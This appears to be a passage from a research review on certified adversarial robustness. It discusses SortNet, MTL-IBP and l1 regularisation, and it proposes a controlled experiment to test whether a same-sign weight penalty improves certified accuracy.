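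SortNet, the exception at $8/255$, is not a ReLU network. Its architecture guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. Like a hard sign constraint, this guarantee holds however the network is trained. It lowers accuracy at $2/255$, but at $8/255$ SortNet leads by more than four points in certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet's success is only weak evidence for building sign constraints into a network, because SortNet limits how far the outputs can move and a sign constraint does not.

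None of these methods has a loss term for the signs of weights, but De Palma and Melis and colleagues use $\ell_1$ regularisation, and Kaulen and colleagues tune its strength. The strongest methods therefore already benefit from smaller weights, so a sign penalty would have to provide a further benefit.

### The missing comparison

None of these papers tests a same-sign penalty against the other methods. Mao and colleagues did not train any networks with a sign constraint, and Lin and colleagues did not report certified accuracy.

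A fair test would train one architecture, such as the seven-layer convolutional network that most of this research uses, with five losses:

- adversarial training with $\ell_1$ regularisation,
- the same loss with a penalty on negative weights,
- the same loss with an equally strong penalty that gives each weight a randomly chosen preferred sign,
- MTL-IBP with $\ell_1$ regularisation,
- MTL-IBP with $\ell_1$ regularisation and the penalty on negative weights.

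The researchers would vary the strength of each penalty and compare certified accuracy at equal ordinary accuracy. They would give every loss the same tuning budget, tune on separate validation images and repeat each run with several random seeds. De Palma's six runs gave confidence intervals of about a quarter of a point at $2/255$ and half a point at $8/255$, so a difference of one point should be detectable. A shorter time limit could speed up verification. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image without changing which settings came out best, and the total time for MTL-IBP at $2/255$ fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

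If the penalty on negative weights beat the penalty with random signs in adversarial training but did not improve MTL-IBP, the IBP loss would already provide the same benefit. The researchers should also record tightness and the number of unstable neurons, to see whether any gain comes from narrower intervals. The penalty could also be applied to departures from a plus and minus labelling instead of to negative weights.

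A first step could be done without any training. Mao and colleagues have published their trained networks, including some with nearly exact bounds, and anyone could search for the labelling that fits the most weights in those networks. If one labelling fitted almost all the weights, a penalty could impose that pattern from the start of training, and a short run would show whether this reduces the loss of accuracy.
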